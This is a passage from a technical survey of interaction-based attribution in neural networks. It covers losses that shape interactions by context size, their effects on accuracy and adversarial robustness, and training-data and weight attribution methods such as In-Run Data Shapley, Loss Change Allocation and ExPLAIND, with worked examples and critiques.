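For a classifier, each class $c$ has its own score and so its own value $\Delta u_c$. A softmax function turns these values into probabilities, just as it does with ordinary class scores. The encouraging loss $L^+(r_1, r_2)$ is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the correct label, so minimising it trains the network to classify correctly from $\Delta u$ alone. The suppressing loss $L^-(r_1, r_2)$ is minus the entropy of the same probabilities. It is lowest when every class is equally likely, meaning that $\Delta u$ contains no information about the class. The full training loss is

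$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_1 L^+ + \lambda_2 L^-,$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual loss on the unmasked input, and the two added losses can have different values of $r_1$ and $r_2$.

In practice, the 2021 method computes $\Delta u$ from randomly drawn sets instead of the average over all sets. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so its average over random sets is at least as high as its value at the average scores. The encouraging loss therefore also penalises outputs that vary from one set to another. The extra passes through the network made training take two to three times as long. For example, training VGG-16 on Tiny-ImageNet took about 27 hours instead of 9.

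The effect of each loss is easy to work out for two classes. Let $d(S)$ be the correct class's score minus the other's, and suppose $d(N) = 3$ for the unmasked input.

- $L^-(0.7, 1)$ is lowest when $d(S_1) = 0.7 \times 3 = 2.1$. The network must still favour the correct class when 30% of the players are masked.
- $L^-(0, 0.5)$ is lowest when $d(S_2) = d(\emptyset)$. A half-masked input must give no more information than a blank one.
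- $L^+(0.6, 1)$ depends on $3 - \tfrac{5}{3} d(S_1)$. If $d(S_1)$ is 1.8, the loss is 0.69. If it is 0, the loss is 0.05, and if it is −1.8, the loss is 0.002. The loss is lowest when the network gets partly masked inputs wrong.

Deng and colleagues first tested the losses on AlexNets for Tiny-ImageNet. Encouraging the range 0.3 to 0.7, for instance, raised the interaction strength $J^{(m)}$ in contexts of that size. Encouraging two separate ranges at once produced a curve with two peaks. The losses can therefore reshape the curve, at least when the measurement uses the same kind of masks as the training.

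### Dropout as an earlier way to suppress interactions

Like these losses, dropout trains a network with parts missing. Zhang and colleagues argued that dropout reduces overfitting by weakening interactions, and found that overfitted samples usually had much stronger interactions than ordinary ones. They proposed an interaction loss that penalises interaction strength directly. The loss's weight controls how strongly training suppresses interactions, and the loss works alongside batch normalisation, which dropout often disrupts. They found the loss more useful in lower layers than in higher ones.

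Dropout at a rate of one half resembles the encouraging loss $L^+(0, 0.5)$ because both train the network to classify when half the players are missing. Dropout usually removes hidden units, though, while the loss masks inputs. Deng and colleagues describe $L^+(0, 0.5)$ as strengthening interactions in small contexts, but Zhang and colleagues report that dropout weakens them.

The two findings are compatible because Zhang and colleagues measured absolute strength, whereas $J^{(m)}$ is relative to the average over all context sizes. A network could also satisfy $L^+(0, 0.5)$ by classifying half-masked inputs using independent effects alone. So encouraging a range of context sizes does not necessarily make interactions at those sizes stronger in absolute terms.

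### Accuracy and overfitting

Deng and colleagues compared normal networks with three kinds of modified network. One suppressed large contexts with $L^-(0.7, 1)$, one encouraged middle contexts with $L^+(0.3, 0.7)$, and one suppressed small contexts with $L^-(0, 0.5)$. They call these low-order, middle-order and high-order networks. The 2021 paper reports these test accuracies, in per cent:

| Network and dataset | Normal | Low-order | Middle-order | High-order |
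|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 88.52 | 86.97 | 86.65 | 88.68 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 90.50 | 89.99 | 90.29 | 90.84 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 90.61 | 89.74 | 90.03 | 90.79 |
| AlexNet, Tiny-ImageNet | 56.00 | 58.68 | 53.88 | 56.12 |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | 56.16 | 55.60 | 55.84 | 55.36 |
| VGG-19, Tiny-ImageNet | 52.56 | 55.04 | 53.36 | 53.28 |

The accuracies are close, although the largest difference from normal training is 2.7 percentage points. The Tiny-ImageNet accuracies are also noisy. The experiment used only 50 of the 200 classes, with 50 test images per class, so each accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point.

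The middle-order networks, trained to strengthen interactions in middle contexts, were less accurate than the normal ones in five of the six comparisons. If the weakness of these interactions limited normal networks' accuracy, strengthening them should have improved it. The result is therefore evidence against treating the U-shaped curve as a performance bottleneck, though the added loss could have harmed accuracy in other ways that hid a benefit.

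In 2025, Deng and colleagues added measurements of the training loss and of the gap between training and test loss:

| Network and dataset | Training loss: low-order / normal / high-order | Loss gap: low-order / normal / high-order |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.093 / 0.004 / 0.004 | 0.384 / 0.580 / 0.761 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.059 / 0.002 / 0.002 | 0.396 / 0.507 / 0.614 |
| AlexNet, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.188 / 0.016 / 0.027 | 1.66 / 2.76 / 2.88 |
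| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.226 / 0.006 / 0.011 | 1.75 / 2.98 / 3.35 |

They conclude that low-order networks fit the training data less well but generalise better, and that high-order networks fit it better but generalise less well. The table clearly shows that low-order networks fit less well, but not that high-order networks fit better. The high-order networks' training losses are no lower than those of normal networks, and on Tiny-ImageNet they are higher.

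Low-order networks can have a smaller loss gap without classifying more new images correctly. On CIFAR-10, adding the gap to the training loss gives a test loss of 0.477 for the low-order AlexNet and 0.584 for the normal one, yet the low-order version was less accurate in the 2021 experiments. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a less confident network can have a lower test loss while making more errors. The low-order network's training loss of 0.093 corresponds to a typical probability of 91% for the correct class, compared with 99.6% for the normal network's loss of 0.004. Stopping normal training at a training loss of 0.093 would show whether the smaller gap has anything to do with context size.

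### Sensitivity to structure

Another experiment tested whether high-order networks rely more on an image's overall structure. It compared accuracy on images with randomly masked patches and images with only the centre visible. High-order networks did much better on the centre-only images, while low-order networks did about equally well on both, or sometimes better on the randomly masked ones. Deng and colleagues conclude that interactions in large contexts capture global structure.

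But the added losses also used random masks during training. $L^-(0, 0.5)$ trains the high-order network to give uninformative outputs when a random half of the patches is missing. A random mask almost never leaves one intact central region, so this training barely affects the network's outputs on images with such a region directly. $L^-(0.7, 1)$ trains the low-order network to keep classifying randomly masked images. The same gap in accuracy could therefore appear even if neither network used global structure. Training with solid blocks instead of scattered masks would help show whether the gap comes from the use of global structure or from the masks used in training.

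### Which interactions an attack changes

The idea that large contexts make networks fragile comes from measurements of adversarial attacks. When Ren and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the average interaction fell from 0.01 to −0.059 in contexts of size $0.95n$ but changed little in contexts smaller than $0.5n$.

They also compared this network with one that had undergone adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data. The table gives each context size's share of the total change in interactions across the 11 sizes they measured. The last two rows, which are not in the paper, multiply these shares by the weight $w^{(m)}$ that each size has in the output, then divide by the row's largest value:

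| Context size | $0.1n$ | $0.3n$ | $0.4n$ | $0.5n$ | $0.7n$ | $0.9n$ | $0.95n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of change, standard | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.021 | 0.066 | 0.219 | 0.383 |
| Share of change, adversarially trained | 0.016 | 0.055 | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.100 | 0.144 | 0.160 |
| Weighted, standard | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Weighted, adversarially trained | 0.29 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

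In the standard network, the attack's effect on the output still comes mostly from large contexts, but it is spread fairly evenly from $0.7n$ to $0.95n$. In the adversarially trained network, the effect peaks at $0.4n$. An attack can therefore succeed without acting mainly through the largest contexts.

Ren and colleagues attribute the pattern in standard networks to larger contexts including more of the perturbation. This is true of any attack on a whole image, because masking half the patches also removes half the perturbation. The attack is designed to maximise damage to the complete image, so its effect should be greatest when nearly everything is visible. One could test this by designing an attack against half-masked images and checking whether the change moves to smaller contexts.

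They also tried to undo attacks by dropping random pixels and filling each gap with the average of its neighbours, arguing that this removes interactions in large contexts. Dropping 30% of the pixels corrected the standard ResNet-18's answer on 44% of attacked images, while masking a square covering 25% of the image corrected it on only 7%. However, averaging neighbouring pixels also smooths away small perturbations directly. The attack had stopped as soon as it succeeded, so many of these images were probably close to the boundary between two classes, where a small change can restore the correct answer.

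Sumiyasu and colleagues found the same strongly negative interactions in large contexts when they attacked a ResNet-18. In Swin-T, a vision transformer, the attack shifted the interactions only slightly, which they suggest may explain why Swin-T is more robust. Swin-T is more robust to very weak attacks, but at the strength used for this measurement the attack had a 100% success rate on both networks, so Swin-T failed as often as ResNet-18 even though its interactions shifted much less.

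### Adversarial accuracy of the modified networks

To test whether networks that rely on large contexts are easier to attack, Deng and colleagues turned to tables. Their attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves a row's values in the direction that increases the loss. No value could move by more than 0.6 in the census data or 0.2 in the television-news data. The percentages of rows classified correctly after the attack were:

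| Network and dataset | Low-order | Normal | Middle-order | High-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, census | 42.40 | 38.22 | 15.93 | 7.31 |
| 8 layers, census | 44.65 | 39.33 | 18.10 | 2.02 |
| 5 layers, television news | 29.76 | 27.01 | 23.70 | 22.00 |
| 8 layers, television news | 28.86 | 25.92 | 22.55 | 20.58 |

None of these networks is robust in absolute terms. Both tasks have two classes, so a classifier that always predicted the more common class would score at least 50% under any attack.

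The two papers describe the training of these networks differently. According to the 2021 paper, the high-order network that scored 7.31% was trained with both $L^+(0.6, 1)$ and $L^-(0, 0.5)$, each with a coefficient of 1. The 2025 paper reports the same 7.31% but describes its high-order networks as trained with $L^-(0, 0.5)$ alone. All 16 figures are identical in the two papers. Separate training runs with different losses would not match to two decimal places on every figure, so the later paper almost certainly reused the earlier results, and the 2021 description is more reliable.

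In the 2021 experiment, the low-order network used $L^+(0, 0.5)$ and $L^-(0.6, 1)$, and the middle-order network used only $L^+(0.3, 0.7)$. All three losses had coefficients of 10, ten times the high-order network's. The networks in the table therefore differ in the number and strength of their added losses as well as in their target context sizes.

The networks' training on masked rows could also explain the results. $L^+(0, 0.5)$ trains the low-order network to classify rows with half the columns masked, which the normal network is not trained to do. $L^+(0.3, 0.7)$ is lower when the middle-order network misclassifies rows with 30% of their columns present. $L^+(0.6, 1)$ is lower when the high-order network misclassifies rows with 60% present, which are much closer to the original rows. Masking replaces a column with its average, so an attack that moves values towards their averages makes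 a row resemble these masked rows. We would therefore expect the order found in all four rows of the table, without assuming anything about interactions in large contexts.

The adversarial accuracy of the middle-order networks is especially hard to explain by context size alone. It was lower than that of the normal networks in every case, falling from 38.22% to 15.93% for the five-layer census network. Normal networks trained on tables have strong interactions in large contexts, so if these were the main cause of fragility, shifting the emphasis to middle contexts should have raised accuracy.

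A simple game also shows that a network could become more fragile without gaining any interactions in large contexts. Suppose a row has 12 columns, and the output is zero until more than six are present, then rises by 1 for each extra column. This game has $\Delta u(0, 0.5) = 0$, as the suppressing loss requires, and all its multi-order interactions are at $m = 5$, the middle context size. Masking one column of the full row lowers the output by 1/6, compared with 1/12 if every column contributed equally. Suppressing the output on half-masked rows leaves fewer columns over which it can build up, so each of those columns adds a larger share.

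Deng and colleagues acknowledge that context size doesn't fully determine robustness, because adversarial training also makes interactions more resistant to attack. Their experiments show that these losses can make a network much easier or slightly harder to attack. To isolate the effect of context size, one could train another network on the same masked rows with ordinary cross-entropy, then compare networks that perform equally well on masked rows but have different curves of $J^{(m)}$.

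## Attributing updates to training examples and to single parameters

The players can also be the examples in a training batch or the network's weights. The payoff is then usually a change in the loss.

### Training examples in a single step

In the original form of this game, Data Shapley, $v(S)$ is the performance of a model trained from scratch on the examples in $S$. Computing the Shapley values exactly for $n$ examples takes $2^n$ training runs. In-Run Data Shapley, introduced in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024), instead defines a separate game for each step of one run and adds up each example's Shapley values over the steps.

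Let $g_j$ be the gradient of example $j$'s training loss, and let $L_{\text{val}}$ be the loss on a validation example, which is not used for training. The value of a set $S$ from the batch $B$ is how much the validation loss would fall if the step used only the examples in $S$:

$$v(S) = L_{\text{val}}(W) - L_{\text{val}}\Bigl(W - \eta \sum_{j \in S} g_j\Bigr).$$

A second-order Taylor expansion gives

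$$v(S) \approx \eta \sum_{j \in S} g_{\text{val}} \cdot g_j \;-\; \frac{\eta^2}{2} \sum_{j \in S} \sum_{k \in S} g_j^\top H g_k,$$

where $g_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient of the validation loss and $H$ is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The dividends are

$$U(\{j\}) = \eta\, g_{\text{val}} \cdot g_j - \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_j^\top H g_j, \qquad U(\{j,k\}) = -\eta^2\, g_j^\top H g_k,$$

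and every larger group has a dividend of zero. The Shapley value shares each pair's dividend equally, so

$$\phi_j = \eta\, g_{\text{val}} \cdot g_j - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_j^\top H \sum_{k \in B} g_k.$$

Wang and colleagues describe the second term as the interaction of $j$ with other examples, but the sum also includes $j$ itself, which is part of its independent effect. They also print the scores as changes in loss, which reverses the sign, although in their experiments they treat negative scores as harmful. The signs here follow the experiments.

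For example, let the validation loss be $\tfrac12(w_1-1)^2 + \tfrac12(w_2-1)^2$, with both weights at 0 and $\eta = 0.2$. The first training example has the gradient (−2, 1). Alone, it moves the weights to (0.4, −0.2) and lowers the loss from 1 to 0.9. The result of the full step depends on the second example:

| Second example's gradient | First-order terms | Independent effects | Interaction | Fall in loss | Shapley values |
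|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1), a copy | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| (1, −2) | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.18, 0.18 |
| (−1, −2) | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1, 0.5 |

The first example moves one weight the right way and the other the wrong way. A copy of it repeats the mistake, while the example in the second row corrects it. The first-order terms are the same in both rows, so we can't use them to distinguish redundant examples from complementary ones.

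### Cost and experiments

Computing a separate gradient for every example would make training many times slower. For a linear layer, however, an example's gradient is the outer product of the layer's input $a_j$ and an error signal $b_j$, so

$$g_j \cdot g_k = (a_j \cdot a_k)(b_j \cdot b_k).$$

Ordinary training already computes both vectors. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, two dot products of 768-entry vectors replace one dot product of 589,824-entry vectors. The second-order term needs only one more backward pass, because $H \sum_k g_k$ is the same for every example in the batch. Wang and colleagues report that training with first-order scores takes about as long as ordinary training, and training with second-order scores takes about twice as long.

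Researchers trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, on the Pile, a large text collection. In a subset of about 10 billion tokens, around 16% of the texts had negative second-order scores. When they removed these texts and retrained the model, it reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps. Filtering with influence functions, which use the finished model to estimate the effect of removing an example, helped slightly less.

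In another test, GPT-4 wrote new passages on topics similar to those of three training texts, and each method ranked about 320,000 training texts by their contribution to the new passages. The original text ranked about 142nd on average by second-order score, 292nd by influence function and 20,917th by word overlap. The paper suggests that data owners may deserve royalties even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. But a high rank shows only that a text contributed more than most others; its absolute contribution may still be tiny.

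Interactions made little difference in these experiments, which is unsurprising because the interaction term contains $\eta^2$ and the learning rate was at most 0.0006. In the rewriting test, first-order scores alone gave an average rank of 146.

The scores assume plain gradient descent, but the GPT-2 run used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Ding and colleagues derived scores for Adam that hold the optimiser's running averages fixed and slow training by about 5%. These scores correlate above 0.99 with the measured effects of single Adam steps. The paper gives the correlation for the older scores as 0.11, 0.74 and 0.84 in different places, so it is unclear how much the correction matters.

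Ding and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring 10%, 20% or 30% of 5,000 film-review sentences and retrained a small language model. Accuracy was 1.7, 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points higher than after random removal. The test set had 872 sentences, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The gains were larger, between 2.6 and 5.2 points, when both scoring and training used plain gradient descent with momentum. They conclude that scores don't transfer between optimisers, but in this experiment they never used one optimiser's scores to choose data for the other.

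### Interactions between examples in different steps

Most pairs of examples never share a batch, and In-Run Data Shapley has no interaction term for them. Suppose a model has one weight, starting at 0, and each example's training loss and the validation loss are both $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.5$, the first example moves the weight to 0.5, and a copy of it in the next step moves the weight to 0.75. The validation loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125 and then to 0.031.

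| | Earlier copy | Later copy |
|---|---|---|
| In-Run score | 0.375 | 0.094 |
| Shapley value from retraining | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Loss increase if we remove it and retrain | 0.094 | 0.094 |

The In-Run scores sum exactly to the total fall of 0.469, but they assign the earlier copy four times as much as the later one. Under retraining, the copies get equal credit, because either one alone would lower the loss by 0.375. Every step in the run starts from weights that the full dataset has already shaped, so the sum of the one-step games is not quite the result of training on a subset of the data, as Wang and colleagues describe it. The In-Run scores measure what each example did in this particular run.

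Unsurprisingly, then, these scores agree only loosely with retraining. *Local Shapley* (2026) compared the two for a graph network trained on Cora, a dataset of linked scientific papers. First-order scores had a correlation of 0.344 with retraining and took 144 seconds to compute, while second-order scores had a correlation of 0.347 and took 260 seconds.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) estimates the effect of removing training data. It gives each example an adjustable weight in the training loss and differentiates the final output with respect to these weights, through the entire training run. This derivative, or metagradient, gives a first-order prediction of the output for every possible subset of the training data (*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, 2026). Ilyas and Engstrom report near-exact predictions of how outputs change with the training data.

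In the example with two copies, the metagradient predicts that removing either copy will increase the loss by 0.063, compared with a true increase of 0.094. It predicts an increase of 0.125 for removing both, but the true increase is 0.469. The prediction for both adds their individual scores, so it does not account for each copy being able to replace the other. Metagradient predictions should work best when the removed data are a small part of the whole.

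*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for every pair of removed examples, using a second-order expansion around the finished model. On six combinations of dataset and model, its predictions of the results of retraining without a group were substantially better than those from summing single influences. When used to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, the method beat earlier methods on five of seven tasks. Choosing data by standard influence scores did worse than choosing at random.

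### Single weights as players

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, divided the change in training loss among the network's weights. Their method, Loss Change Allocation, follows a straight line from the weights before a step to the weights after it. Weight $i$ receives

$$A_i = \Delta w_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L(W + s\,\Delta W)}{\partial w_i}\,ds.$$

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, these amounts add up to the change in the loss. A negative amount means the weight's movement reduced the loss. The simplest estimate multiplies each weight's movement by its gradient at the start of the step. Lan and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at the start, midpoint and end with weights of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6, and used shorter intervals where necessary. They computed the gradients on the whole training set, which makes the method much slower than training.

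For a single step, this formula is the Aumann-Shapley value, which Shapley and the game theorist Robert Aumann developed in the 1970s for games with infinitely many tiny players. Here, the players are tiny pieces of each weight's change, added so that the same fraction of every weight's change is complete at any moment. Integrated Gradients applies the same formula to input variables.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding formula for ordinary games. Like the pair indices earlier, the Shapley value is an average over $p$ from 0 to 1, here of a player's expected marginal contribution when each other player is present with probability $p$. For patch 1 in the three-patch example, this expected contribution is $2 + 3p + 6p^2$, so the Shapley value is 5.5. Setting $p = 1/2$ instead of averaging gives the Banzhaf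 value, 5.

The ordinary Shapley value, which treats each weight as either moved or not moved, can differ from the Aumann-Shapley value. Suppose the loss falls by $w_1^2 w_2$ as both weights go from 0 to 1. Moving either weight alone has no effect, so the ordinary Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2. The Aumann-Shapley values are 2/3 and 1/3, because the loss changes more steeply with the first weight along the path from 0 to 1.

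Over many steps, Loss Change Allocation also depends on the path the weights take. If the loss is a constant minus $w_1 w_2$ and both weights rise together from 0 to 1, each receives half the credit for the decrease. If $w_1$ rises to 1 before $w_2$ starts to rise, $w_2$ receives all the credit. Two training runs that end with the same weights can therefore have different allocations.

Lan and colleagues applied Loss Change Allocation to small networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. In a ResNet-20 trained by gradient descent with momentum, only 50.7% of the weights helped reduce the loss in an average step. Individual weights switched between helping and hurting, and reversed direction every 6.7 steps on average. Many of these reversals seemed to be oscillations around local minima.

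Updates to the first and last layers of the ResNet-20 raised the training loss on net in ten runs. Freezing the first layer at its initial weights didn't improve the network, because the other layers then reduced the loss by less. Freezing the last layer did lower the training loss. A weight's allocation therefore doesn't show what would happen if the weight were frozen, because its effect on the loss depends on how the other weights move.

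### Examples, weights and steps together

*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's output on an input $x$ by training example, weight and training step at once. For weight $i$ at step $s$, the method averages $\partial f(x)/\partial w_i$ along the step and multiplies it by the part of the weight's change that came from example $k$. These products, plus terms for weight decay, sum exactly to the trained model's output minus its output before training.

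The result holds for AdamW as well as for gradient descent with momentum. Like Rofin and colleagues, ExPLAIND uses the same Adam divisor for every part, so an example's share doesn't include its influence on the divisor.

In practice, a finite sum approximates the integral. With 100 points per step, the decomposition reproduced every classification of three small networks, but with 10 points it reproduced only 74.8% of a small transformer's classifications. A million weights, 10,000 examples and 1,000 steps would give $10^{13}$ scores for one output, so Eichin and colleagues usually add up scores over examples or layers before storing them.

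One of their experiments studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and much later learns to generalise. They trained a transformer on addition modulo 113. It fitted the training data by about step 800 but reached full test accuracy only at step 1,939. The scores suggested that the middle layers learned a general method first and that the input and output layers then adapted to it. Eichin and colleagues tested this by copying the trained attention layer and the next linear layer into a network with otherwise random weights. The new network generalised within 200 steps, which is much stronger evidence for this explanation than the scores alone.

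They also studied EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights. The scores attribute most of the early fall in loss to the MLP layers, and attribute more to attention layers in the middle of the network after about step 60,000. At each of 37 saved checkpoints, they simulated one step on a new batch. The average loss change was $-6 \times 10^{-4}$, and the scores reproduced it with an average error of about $4 \times 10^{-8}$. This confirms the arithmetic for the simulated steps, but doesn't cover the many steps the original training run took between checkpoints.

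ExPLAIND does less well at predicting the effect of removing training data. In tests on small image networks, its scores for examples did about as well as TracIn's and slightly worse than TRAK's, and none of the three methods did well. TracIn is an earlier method that, in its ideal form, is equivalent to first-order In-Run Data Shapley. The two copies in the earlier example show why scores that sum exactly don't help here. ExPLAIND would also credit the copies with 0.375 and 0.094, but removing either one changes the result by 0.094.

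### How these splits relate to input interactions

Decomposing an update by input interaction splits it according to which part of an example's output produced each component. The methods above don't make this distinction. For example, a photograph can have a high In-Run score whether the network learned from its separate patches or only from their combination.

The two kinds of split can be combined. Take the earlier model $v = (w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)^2$, with weights (1, 2) and a learning rate of 0.01. The step is (0.06, 0.06), and the output rises from 9 to 9.7344. The average gradient along the step is 6.12 for each weight. Multiplying it by each component of the step gives:

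| | First weight | Second weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component from independent effects | 0.1224 | 0.2448 | 0.3672 |
| Component from the interaction | 0.2448 | 0.1224 | 0.3672 |
| Whole step | 0.3672 | 0.3672 | 0.7344 |

Splitting by weight gives only the bottom row, and splitting by input interaction gives only the last column. Neither shows that the first weight's contribution comes mostly from the interaction, while the second weight's comes mostly from independent effects. If the batch had several examples, we could also split each cell by example.

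### Retraining on every combination of data

When training data is divided into only a few groups, we can train a model on every combination of groups and measure the interactions directly. Heidari and colleagues did this in October 2026 for models that solve modular arithmetic problems step by step. They sorted the training problems by number of operators, from two to five, and randomly split each type in half. This gave eight groups and 256 combinations. They trained on each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 768 runs, and measured accuracy every two epochs.

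For test problems with five operators, training problems with three and four operators contributed most early in training, and five-operator problems became more important later. Some pairwise Banzhaf interactions also changed sign. The interaction between the two halves of the five-operator data was positive around when the models learned the task, but by the last checkpoint it was about −0.20, with a range of −0.22 to −0.17 across seeds.

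Because the halves are random, they contain the same kinds of problem, so the early synergy probably reflects the amount of data rather than complementary content. Suppose that accuracy at an early checkpoint is 0 with neither half, 10% with either one and 60% with both. The interaction is +0.4. If the accuracies later become 0, 80% and 95%, the interaction is −0.65. A model trained on less data may also have taken fewer steps by the same epoch. Comparing the models after equal numbers of steps would separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of the number of steps.

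Interactions between groups of data explained up to 66% of the variation in accuracy across combinations of groups during training, and 22% at the end. So the effect of adding a group can depend heavily on when we measure it and which other groups are present.

With more groups, training on every combination soon becomes impossible. Heidari and colleagues therefore fit a tensor network to a sample of combinations and use it to predict the rest. They tested this on a task with 24 groups, which they had designed to contain strong interactions. After fitting to 1,024 combinations, or 0.006% of the total, their best model had a normalised squared error of 0.07, compared with 0.67 for a model that adds a fixed amount for each group. The advantage was smaller when they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on facts about sport and music, where a single tensor network explained 67% of the variation and the additive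 model 58%.

Researchers often test data attribution by adding up the scores of the individual examples in each subset and checking whether the totals rank the retrained models correctly. Heidari and colleagues show that even exact Shapley values can fail this test. Suppose training succeeds only if the data include group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. Each group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so every pair of groups has a total of 1/2, even though training succeeds with four of the six pairs and fails with the other two.

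The same loss of information appeared in a retraining experiment with eight groups. One tensor network's direct predictions for unseen combinations had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the measured results. When Heidari and colleagues replaced these predictions with sums of the network's own Shapley values, the correlation fell to 0.36. For a kernel model without tensor structure, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.39, so most of the loss came from reducing the predictions to one score per group.
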